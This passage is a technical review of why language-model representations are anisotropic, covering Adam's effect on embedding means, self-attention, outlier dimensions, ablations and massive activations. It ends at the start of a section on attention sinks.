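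Many newer models don't subtract the average of the coordinates or add a constant b, so they lack this guarantee, but their token embeddings can still be anisotropic. Kulkarni and colleagues used this kind of normalisation in models of three sizes, and the rows of the unembedding matrices had average cosines of 0.91, 0.79 and 0.66. A common component in the representations is enough to produce a push, even if no single direction has a negative dot product with all of them.

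The best test of the explanation is to weaken the gradient's push on rare tokens. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) identified one part of that gradient as the key cause of degeneration and scaled it down during training. This reduced the degeneration, and they report better results in language modelling, word similarity and translation. Gao and colleagues instead added their CosReg penalty from the start of training, which raised BLEU from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English. They don't report how much scores vary between runs.

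Adding the same vector m to every row of the unembedding matrix doesn't change a model's predictions, because it adds m·h to every logit, where h is the final hidden state, and the softmax ignores a constant that all the logits share. Gao and colleagues believed that a narrow cone of token embeddings limits what a model can express, but a shared offset can't have this effect at the output. The offset could still matter in models with weight tying, which use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding, as the models in Gao and colleagues' experiments did.

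### How Adam moves the mean

The push on rare tokens is only part of the explanation, because under plain stochastic gradient descent the mean of the rows can't move. The correct row moves by (1 − p_t)·h and the others by −p_i·h, and these movements cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point this out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* and attribute the mean's drift to Adam, the optimiser that most language models use.

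Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient (the second moment). Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this average for token embeddings during training and found it roughly proportional to how often each token occurs. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times as large for the same gradient. Suppose the model's hidden state is h, and it gives the correct token probability 0.6 and two others 0.3 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the three tokens' output embeddings in proportion to 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, which add up to zero. If Adam makes the last step ten times as large because that token is rare, the total becomes −0.9h, and the mean embedding moves away from h.

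The proposed remedy, coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the whole vocabulary. All rows then have the same effective learning rate, so their movements cancel again. The table compares standard Adam with coupled Adam. The mean-norm ratio is calculated from the rows of the matrix, and accuracy is averaged over seven language tasks.

| Parameters and training tokens | Mean-norm ratio | Test loss | Accuracy (%) |
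|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6 → 35.0 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5 → 39.2 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2 → 39.6 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1 → 44.1 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6 → 44.7 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0 → 49.2 |

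Coupled Adam removed most of the offset in every model, which is strong evidence that the second moment causes it. Performance changed very little. Models of the two larger sizes did slightly worse with the amount of data that makes best use of the computing budget, and practically the same with four times as much. Those comparisons rest on one run each, so even the signs of the differences are uncertain. The loss depends very little on the offset, which is a more striking result than the gains on large datasets that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk emphasise.

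Results on cosine-based tests changed much more. In the 125-million-parameter model, the correlation between word-embedding cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. As with static word vectors, correcting the geometry improved cosine-based results much more than it improved the results of networks that could learn to compensate.

A further experiment mainly varied the length of the rows, so it is weak evidence that the loss is also independent of isotropy. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk scaled the shared second moment up and down, and the partition-function score ranged from 0.01 to 0.97 while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. But the mean-norm ratio never exceeded 0.06. The rows were roughly 20 times as long at one extreme as at the other, and the partition-function score falls when vectors get longer.

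In the largest models, some offset remained even with coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, because it lets gradients from the input side reach the same matrix. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that tying was associated with less anisotropy in much smaller models. In their 28-million-parameter model, it lowered the average cosine of the rows from 0.79 to 0.69 and raised the effective rank from 74% to 81% of its maximum. Tying is therefore unlikely to be a general cause of anisotropy, though it could have a different effect in larger models or with coupled Adam.

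Adam may also explain outlier dimensions. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. It tentatively attributes these values to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors. The explanation is plausible because Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, has preferred axes. Rotating the parameters rotates gradient descent's updates in the same way, but not Adam's, so a model trained with Adam can treat individual coordinates differently.

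### Is self-attention enough?

Rare tokens and Adam's treatment of them don't directly explain anisotropy in networks without a large vocabulary. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the average cosine similarity between representations in models that process text as characters or bytes, where few symbols are rare. Every model had a high average in at least one layer, and the averages tended to be highest in models that used only characters or bytes for both input and output.

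Godey and colleagues then tested transformers for speech and images. In three speech models, every layer had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. The image transformers varied more, and one, MiT, was close to isotropic. Most convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring parts of an image with fixed filters instead of attention, were also isotropic.

Godey and colleagues' comparison with convolutional networks is imperfect. They flattened all the values in a convolutional layer into one vector describing a whole image, whereas a transformer has a separate vector for each patch. CvT, one of the networks in the convolutional group, also uses attention but was isotropic. Along with MiT, it suggests that attention doesn't always produce a high average cosine similarity.

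To study attention without the influence of data, Godey and colleagues took an untrained transformer block with BERT's initial weights and added the same vector to every input. The output had a slightly higher average cosine than the input, whatever the length of the added vector. As that vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning each token gave more of its attention to a few others. The effect was small for short vectors. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that an untrained block cannot show how training changes the effect.

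The later version therefore follows a BERT model through training. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can attend to. A softmax then turns the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights. During training, the average query and the average key moved in similar or opposite directions, the dot products grew, and attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that this makes the representations drift.

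The algebra supports only part of this account. Write a query as q̄ + q′ and a key as k̄ + k′, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. Their dot product is

(q̄ + q′)·k̄ + (q̄ + q′)·k′.

The first term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. A common component in the keys therefore can't make attention sharper, even if it aligns with the average query. A common component in the queries can sharpen attention through q̄·k′, by raising the scores of the same tokens whatever the query. Drift could therefore help heads that always attend to particular tokens, but it is less useful for heads whose targets depend on the context.

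Godey and colleagues also report that, in some models, the average cosine did not correlate across layers with the length of the mean representation. They take this as a sign that drift is not the only cause of anisotropy. But the average cosine can't be high without a shared offset, and the correlation can fail just because some layers have longer vectors than others.

Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training had optimised their final layer normalisation for isotropy. Pythia models use ordinary self-attention, so attention alone can't force the final representations to be anisotropic.

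Earlier layers of the same models are anisotropic. Schulte and Rügamer found average cosines near 0.8 through most layers of Pythia-6.9B, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that a single direction dominates the variance in the middle of Pythia-1.4B. These findings are compatible with much more isotropic final representations if the final normalisation removes most of the unevenness, since its learned constants can shrink a dominant coordinate and shift the mean.

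Ben-Artzy and Schwartz provide the best evidence that attention contributes to anisotropy. They compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a fixed-size summary updated after each token. The pairs were Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B, compared on about 500,000 representations from educational web text. The state-space models had a higher IsoScore and a smaller share of variance in the first principal direction. Their effective rank was also higher, except in the last layers.

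They also measured Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. After each attention layer, the share of the first principal direction jumped and the effective rank dropped. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. Because this happens within one model, differences in training data or optimiser can't explain it.

The large difference in anisotropy had little effect on how much information the representations held. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed one token's representation through a narrow network, put the reconstruction back into the model, and measured how much the predictions changed. For the same degree of compression, the predictions changed by similar amounts in transformers and state-space models, except in the last layer of the state-space models. Linear readouts restricted to a given number of dimensions also recovered facts, such as a person's occupation,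 about equally well from both. Mamba models predict text about as well as transformers of the same size, so the extra isotropy seems neither to help nor to hurt much on these tasks.

Attention alone can't determine how anisotropic a model is, since transformers differ widely in anisotropy. In Schulte and Rügamer's measurements, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had much lower average cosines than Pythia-6.9B. Token embeddings vary even more. Yet the six recent models that *Kronecker Embeddings* compares, including the extremely anisotropic GPT-OSS-120B, organise their vocabularies similarly. After centring, the nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly other spellings of the same token, such as "Run" or "run" with a space in front, rather than related words such as "running". Comparing finished models can't identify which part of the training recipe accounts for the differences in anisotropy.

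### Gradients along the data surface

Bernas and colleagues propose a more general mechanism that could affect any layer. They assume that the representations near a given point lie close to a smooth surface. Over short distances the surface is almost flat, so a small step from the point to a nearby representation is mostly tangent to the surface, with only a small part at right angles to it.

On the parabola y = x²/2, for example, moving 0.1 from the origin along x, the tangent direction, changes y by only 0.005. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so the weights that multiply x get gradients 20 times as large as those that multiply y. Training then strengthens the weights along x, later layers come to depend more on x, and the next gradients become even larger for x relative to y. Bernas and colleagues argue that this feedback makes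 the tangent directions dominant.

The effect should be strongest where the representations stay closest to their centre. Bernas and colleagues argue that this applies to frequent tokens, whose embeddings moved less between training checkpoints. The correlation between log frequency and movement was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, and about −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could produce the same correlation, so the correlation isn't specific evidence for the surface argument.

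For the main test, they collected representations from the first 30% of training in ten language models and used the top principal directions as a proxy for the tangent directions. They then compared gradient strength along these directions with gradient strength along an equal number of orthogonal directions. Early in training, gradients were often more than ten times as strong along the principal directions. This ratio usually fell later. In the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6. Removing the principal directions also made the gradients more isotropic than removing the orthogonal ones did.

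This test would probably succeed even if the surface had no effect on the result. The measured gradient is a sum of products δ·(x − μ), where x is the representation, μ is its mean and δ is the error signal. If δ is unrelated to x, the expected squared gradient along any direction is proportional to the variance of x in that direction. The principal directions have the most variance by definition, so they should also have the strongest gradients. This also explains why removing those directions makes the gradients more even.

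The results therefore fit a simpler feedback loop, in which directions that already have high variance get larger gradients. This loop could still explain how anisotropy grows during training. Bernas and colleagues also suggest that the resulting reduction in dimension may help generalisation, but none of their experiments measure performance.

### Noise in the gradients

Rudman and Eickhoff cited a different kind of anisotropy as a reason uneven representations might generalise well. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2018 that the noise in stochastic gradient descent helps generalisation because it is anisotropic, with more variance in some directions than others.

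Near a minimum of the loss, a random step raises the loss on average by half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the variance of the noise. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the others. Noise with a total variance of 1 raises the loss by 50 if it all lies in the steep direction, but by only about 0.1 if it spreads evenly. Zhu and colleagues found that the noise in stochastic gradient descent tends to lie in steep directions. This noise can therefore drive training out of narrow minima and leave it in flatter ones, which often generalise better.

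Evidence that uneven noise in the weights helps is not evidence that uneven representations help, because the directions involved belong to different spaces. A point in weight space describes a whole network, while a point in the space of a layer's outputs, where representations lie, describes one input.

Anisotropy in a model's representations is partly related to anisotropy in its gradient noise. A layer's weight gradient is the product of its input and an error signal, so an anisotropic input tends to make the noise anisotropic too. But the error signals also vary unevenly, which can make the noise anisotropic even if the representations are isotropic. The penalty that Recanatesi and colleagues derived from noise in the output weights is a more direct link. Training noise could cause anisotropic representations through this penalty, but whether the noise also improves generalisation is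 a separate question.

### What 108 small language models show

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the connection between geometry and performance by training 108 small language models. The models follow the design of OLMo, an openly documented language model, and have between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Each of the six sizes has 18 versions, which differ in batch size, weight decay, peak learning rate, final learning rate or the amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens).

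The main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a percentage of its maximum. Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss on text like their training data, with a rank correlation of −0.70. There were many exceptions. The effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

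After adjustment for model size and training settings, the correlation fell to −0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. Effective rank also did not improve predictions of the loss from size, computing power and number of tokens.

The training settings themselves changed the effective rank in a regular way, but not always in the direction that improved the loss:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss on familiar text |
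|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Higher | Falls at first, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Higher | Worse in the smallest models, often better in larger ones |
| Higher final learning rate | Higher | Worse |
| More tokens, with larger batches | Higher | Better |
| Higher peak learning rate | Little change | Often better in small models, worse in larger ones |

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to the mix of tokens in each update. In a small batch, frequent tokens dominate the gradient and push many rows in similar directions. A large batch includes more rare tokens and averages out some of the imbalance. This may also explain why they found that training on more tokens benefits effective rank, because they increased the batch size along with the amount of text to keep the number of updates similar.

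These results show that effective rank is a poor guide to which small model is better, but they are weaker evidence that it has no effect. If larger batches reduce the loss partly by raising the effective rank, then adjusting for batch size removes that benefit from the correlation. Testing whether effective rank itself affects the loss would require changing it while keeping the training settings the same. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational.

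Loss on familiar text predicted performance on shifted data better than effective rank did. On programming code from another collection, the models' loss had a nearly linear relationship with their loss on familiar text, but little consistent relationship with effective rank. This shift may be mild, since the training collection, the Pile, also contains code. Both measures were worse at predicting the results of fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical text.

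Low rank can make a model fragile even when it does no harm in normal use. The clearest sign of this came from quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Some 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay had a very low effective rank and a good loss, but performed much worse after quantisation.

Most of the study concerns weights rather than representations. Kulkarni and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the last token's final representation. Its raw correlation with the loss was 0.77, while the correlation for the unembedding matrix was negative. A simple adjustment for model size and number of tokens reduced the 0.77 to −0.01. Larger models probably use a smaller percentage of their available dimensions and also have a lower loss, which would explain the raw correlation. Kulkarni and colleagues did not study the middle layers, where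 much of the anisotropy in transformers appears.

The results also may not apply to models of practical size. The smallest models have only 64 coordinates per representation, and batch size changed the effective rank much less in the larger ones. The adjusted correlation between effective rank and loss was close to zero in the two smallest sizes but −0.48 in the 75-million-parameter models, the only size at which it was statistically significant. With 18 models per size, the difference between sizes could be due to chance, but the relation could also become stronger as models grow.

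### Late-training degradation in small models

Some small Pythia models get worse near the end of training, which is called saturation. Earlier studies of these models linked it to the low effective rank of the unembedding matrix. The link is plausible because a model can adjust its tens of thousands of logits in only a few independent ways if this matrix has little weight in most directions.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that each layer runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in the usual sequence, rather than in parallel on the same input. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo model.

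Kulkarni and colleagues then trained the OLMo model on 8 billion tokens with small batches. Its effective rank became very low, but its loss did not rise. Low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. They also conclude that it is not necessary, but showing this would require a model that degrades while its effective rank stays high, and neither Pythia-14M nor the OLMo models did so.

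The speed of the collapse may matter more than the final rank. In Pythia-14M the effective rank dropped abruptly, while in the OLMo model with small batches it declined gradually. Pythia-14M's unembedding matrix also had a much larger top singular value than the OLMo models' matrices. A training instability could cause both the abrupt drop and the higher loss, and Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel blocks contribute to it.

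## Why removing outlier dimensions damages predictions

Researchers remove directions from representations either after the model has run or while it is running. In all-but-the-top and in Timkey and van Schijndel's similarity tests, they edit vectors the network has already computed, then compare them. In an ablation, they change a representation during the run, so the later layers and the unembedding matrix receive the changed version. Deleting a large, nearly constant coordinate can improve comparisons between finished vectors, but deleting it while the model is running can badly damage predictions, because later weights may depend on its value.

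### What a deletion does to the logits

Let h be the final representation after normalisation, and let u be a direction of length 1. Removing u leaves h − (u·h)u. The logits are Wh, where W is the unembedding matrix, so the removal changes them by

−(u·h)Wu.

The number u·h is the size of the representation's component along u. The vector Wu contains one weight for each vocabulary entry. Deleting the component leaves the probabilities unchanged if all these weights are equal, and otherwise shifts probability from some entries to others.

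A toy model has a vocabulary of three words, "the", "dog" and "Oslo", whose rows in W are (0.6, 0), (0.2, 1) and (0, 1.5). The first coordinate of the representation is always 5, and the second depends on the context. For the representation (5, 1), the logits are 3, 2 and 1.5. Deleting the first coordinate changes them by −5 × (0.6, 0.2, 0) = (−3, −1, 0), which leaves 0, 1 and 1.5.

| Representation | "the" | "dog" | "Oslo" |
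|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1), weak context | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| (0, 1), first coordinate deleted | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| (5, 5), strong context | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| (0, 5), first coordinate deleted | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The deletion changes the most likely word from "the" to "Oslo" when the context gives little information, but leaves "Oslo" in first place when the context strongly favours it.

The size of a change in the logits is also a poor guide to its effect on predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final representations of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, and compared this with equally large changes in random directions. The changes along the weakest directions moved the logits less, but on average they changed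 the predicted probabilities several times as much. The most likely words differ largely along those weak directions, so a small change there can determine whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass".

### A constant or a signal

Suppose a coordinate has the value x for one input and averages m over many inputs. Setting it to zero changes the logits by −m·Wu − (x − m)·Wu. The first part is the same for every input, so it acts like a fixed bias towards some words. The second part contains the coordinate's information about this particular input.

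Replacing the coordinate with its average (mean ablation) removes only its variation between inputs and keeps the constant. In the three-word example, the first coordinate is always 5, so mean ablation changes nothing, although zeroing changed a prediction. If zeroing does much more damage than mean ablation, the model's predictions depend mainly on the constant. If mean ablation also does damage, they depend on differences between inputs. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) uses mean ablation to find neurons in the last feed-forward block that affect the prediction of rare words, but the best-known studies of outlier dimensions set them to zero.

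Later layers can depend on a constant coordinate because their weights were learned with it in place. Normalisation also depends on it. Suppose a representation has one coordinate of 30 and 99 coordinates of 1 or −1. Dividing by the root mean square, about 3.16, shrinks the small coordinates to about 0.32 in magnitude. If the large coordinate is set to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1 and the small coordinates stay near 1 in magnitude, which is about three times as large as the next layer normally receives. If the large coordinate were instead replaced by its average, and that average were 30, nothing would change.

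*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example of what such a constant can contain. Multiplying the model's average state by its output matrix gives the highest scores to commas and words such as "and", "the" and "in". A separate trainable output bias could have done the same, but adding one shortened the average state by only 6%. The paper suggests that the constant also has other roles, such as keeping the scale of the normalisation steady. It is also possible that training did not favour storing the constant in the bias over storing it in the average state.

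Because a constant adds nothing to the covariance, damage from losing one is no evidence that a model needs its variance to be uneven.

### Two coordinates in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known ablation of this kind in *BERT Busters*. In the normalisation that ends each layer, they looked for coordinates whose learned scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half the layers. The base version of BERT had two such coordinates out of 768.

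Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several tasks, then set the scaling factors and biases of these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers. This changed 48 weights, less than 0.0001% of the total. The scores are percentages or correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Full model | Change after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | −44.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.8 | −32.3 |
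| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 84.1 | −27.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5 | −20.8 |

Zeroing random pairs of other coordinates changed the average score on any task by at most about one point. However, zeroing 48 weights is a larger intervention than it sounds, because those weights control two coordinates of every token in every layer.

Most of the damage came from the effect on later layers. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the two coordinates in BERT before any fine-tuning. The model's loss at filling in masked words rose from 2.30 to 2.67 when they did this in the last two layers, and to 4.53 when they did it in all twelve. Zeroing the coordinates only in the last layer did little harm. Outliers can also compound. In GPT-2 large, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six made the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than 300 times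 as high.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuning runs. Removing the outliers lowered average accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 58.4%. They found that the removal probably does this damage by disrupting attention. In the intact model, many attention heads make most tokens attend to the same few positions, usually separators and punctuation marks. In an example they plotted, removing the outliers eliminated this pattern. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger values in the outlier coordinates generally received more attention, except in some of the first and last layers.

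In many layers, these values were also larger for tokens that are common in the training data. To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller BERT on altered text. With normal word frequencies, removing the most harmful outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI from 79.6% to 66.9%. When they replaced many frequent tokens with random rare ones, removal lowered it only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

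This supports a role for frequency, but the replacements also garbled the text, and the resulting model was worse even before its outlier was removed. The third version, with about a tenth as many separator tokens, had the most damaging outlier, and removing it lowered the score from 79.2% to 47.4%. If frequent separators were the main cause, that version should have been less sensitive to the removal.

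### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

Newer models that predict the next token also have outlier dimensions, and their function is clearer. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and predicted the first token of the word that came after each passage.

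They worked with the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, so the logit formula applies exactly. To find the outliers, they ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages and selected each coordinate whose median value fell in the top 1%. This gave 4 to 38 outlier dimensions per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120. They then set either these dimensions or all the others to zero. The last three columns give accuracy as a percentage.

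| Model | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

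Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so outlier dimensions matter more than typical ones. But random dimensions have much smaller values, and zeroing them removes a much shorter vector, so the result doesn't show that outlier dimensions matter more relative to their size. Xu's comparison with random changes of equal length would be a fairer control.

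In the first five models in the table, the outlier dimensions mostly favour common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only these dimensions, OLMo2 predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. This strategy is crude but has some use, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers. Zeroing the outliers instead made the predictions more varied. The number of different tokens Pythia predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116, and it predicted common words less often.

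The outlier dimensions favour common words even when a rarer word is correct. When Pythia predicts "States", its 36 outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". It predicts "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions together raise that word's logit by more. In the three-word example, the constant first coordinate likewise favours "the", and the second can outweigh it.

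In OLMo2, the outliers lower the logits of common words less than those of rarer words, which has the same effect.

Macocco and colleagues report results only for setting the outlier dimensions to zero. If the outliers' contribution is as constant as the "States" example suggests, replacing each dimension with its mean value should do much less damage. It would probably still do some, because the values of many outlier dimensions vary with the frequency of the word the model predicts next.

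In two of the remaining three models, OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the logits nearly cancel, which explains why zeroing them hardly matters. Large values therefore don't guarantee a large effect, as Timkey and van Schijndel's test on the last layer of GPT-2 had already suggested. The function of the outliers in the third model, Stable-12B, is still unknown. Zeroing them reduced accuracy more than in any other model and made the predictions less varied, but they did not clearly favour particular words.

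### The opposite effect in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often and rare words less often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and in the definition of an outlier may explain the contrast.

Another possible reason is where BERT adds its preference for common words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) shows that BERT's prediction head, which comes after the last layer, includes another normalisation whose learned bias raises the probability of common words. In the base version, the representations before this step are nearly at right angles to the bias, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08, so they contain little of this preference.

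Puccetti and colleagues removed outliers from the layers before this step, so the bias remained while the information about the context deteriorated. In the three-word example, this is like going from (5, 5) to (5, 1), which changes the prediction from "Oslo" to "the". Macocco and colleagues zeroed coordinates after the final normalisation, which removed part of the bias. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

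### Weakening the preference for common words

Weakening a component can have different effects from deleting it. Kobayashi and colleagues also studied GPT-2, where the bias of the final normalisation has the same role as in BERT. Removing this bias raised the perplexity of GPT-2 small from 19.4 to 65.9, but that of the largest GPT-2 only from 11.4 to 12.1, so the larger model evidently depended on it much less. In the largest model, reducing the bias to 70% made generated text more varied and slightly more similar to human writing.

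Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for the preference in newer models. They fitted a direction d so that the logits Wd match the logarithms of the words' frequencies as closely as possible. Splitting the final representation into λd and a remainder at right angles to d gives

p(word) ∝ frequency(word)^λ × L(word),

where L comes from the remainder. When λ is 1, word frequency counts in full. When it is 0, the frequency term disappears, and when it is negative, the term favours rare words. The formula is approximate because d reproduces the frequencies only approximately.

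In ordinary text, λ starts high and falls as the model reads more context, whereas in shuffled text it stays high. The fall is compatible with Macocco and colleagues' finding that the outliers push predictions towards common words in every context, because λ measures the whole representation. As the context becomes more informative, other dimensions can cancel part of a constant contribution from the outliers.

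Liu and colleagues then multiplied λ by different factors while nine models solved school mathematics problems. Multiplying it by 0.65 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 87.7% to 89.4%, and multiplying it by 0.5 raised that of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 93.0% to 94.3%. No other model improved by a statistically significant amount. These gains are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues picked the best factor for each model after seeing the results. Large reductions in λ sharply lowered the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models. A preference for common words can therefore be stronger than a task requires, but the best strength depends on the model.

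### Task knowledge in a single coordinate

Outlier dimensions can also carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five two-class tasks. They defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate with at least five times the average variance. A coordinate that is always 30 would not count because it has no variance, although it would be an outlier under the definition Macocco and colleagues use.

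For each model, the researchers took the coordinate with the highest variance and classified every sentence by whether its value was above or below a threshold. They chose the threshold on training data and tested it on other examples. In GPT-2, this single coordinate gave an average score of 79.7, compared with 81.9 for the full model, with a reported average relative drop of 2.85%. The drop was 6.12% for ALBERT and 16.33% for BERT.

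In BERT, other coordinates sometimes did much better than the one with the highest variance. On a question-answering task (QNLI), the highest-variance coordinate scored about 22% below the full model, while the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance scored only 0.56% below. A coordinate's variance was strongly correlated with how well it classified on its own. But the thresholds tested were 0.5 apart, which is coarse for coordinates that vary little, so they may have exaggerated the correlation.

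A constant can't separate two classes, so these coordinates must contain information that differs between inputs. The experiment fits the I-STAR results, in which making models more anisotropic during fine-tuning usually helped. However, it shows only that one coordinate is often enough to separate the classes. Other coordinates could contain the same information, so deleting the outlier might do little harm. Neural collapse could also explain the result, because each class then clusters tightly around its mean, and any coordinate in which the two means differ can separate the classes. The result may not extend to tasks with many classes, or to predicting the next word.

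### What the damage proves about generalisation

Damage after an ablation shows that a finished model depends on the component the researcher removed, but not that it generalises better than a model trained without that component. Kovaleva and colleagues provide some evidence on this by also disabling BERT's two outliers before fine-tuning. The model then scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than normal, depending on the task. On sentence similarity it lost 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when they disabled the outliers after fine-tuning. The rest of the network could therefore compensate for most of the loss during fine-tuning.

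A constant vector c in the final representation is even easier to replace. One can subtract c from every final representation and add Wc to the logits as a fixed bias. The predictions stay exactly the same, while the average cosine may fall a great deal. Zeroing c without adding the bias does damage because it removes the preference for common words, so the damage is not evidence that the model benefits from storing that preference as an offset in its representations.

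The experiments also don't compare the damage on training and new examples. If an ablation raises the loss equally on both, the generalisation gap stays the same. Ablation does reduce accuracy on new examples, but this could reflect a general loss of ability rather than worse generalisation.

A preference for common words might hinder generalisation when word frequencies change. A model trained on general web text has a bias that suits that text but will be partly wrong for, say, chemistry papers. Further training can adjust the bias. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts about machine learning, the correlation between its bias and the word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. They did not test whether the original bias had harmed the model's predictions on the abstracts.

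Models can also predict well without relying on outlier dimensions. Removing these dimensions cost Llama-3-8B 7.4 points but barely affected Gemma-9B, although the intact models were about equally accurate. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the outliers helped Llama.

After 4,000 training steps, Pythia-12B had 38 outlier dimensions and an accuracy of 31.1%, and zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. By the end of training, its accuracy was 43.0%, and zeroing the outliers lowered it by 8.7 points. The model had therefore reached most of its final accuracy before it depended much on these dimensions, although they may have contributed to the later gains.

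## Massive activations and whether models need them

Massive activations are larger and much rarer than outlier dimensions, occurring in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, loosely define them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B they found at most four among roughly 40,000 values for a short text. All four were in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged about 2,557, while the median was 0.2. Neither coordinate was among the model's ten outlier dimensions.

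Recent models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* that 20 of 24 open-weight models meet the 2024 definition. The largest activation ranges from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to almost 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

### How a first token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through several Llama and Qwen models.

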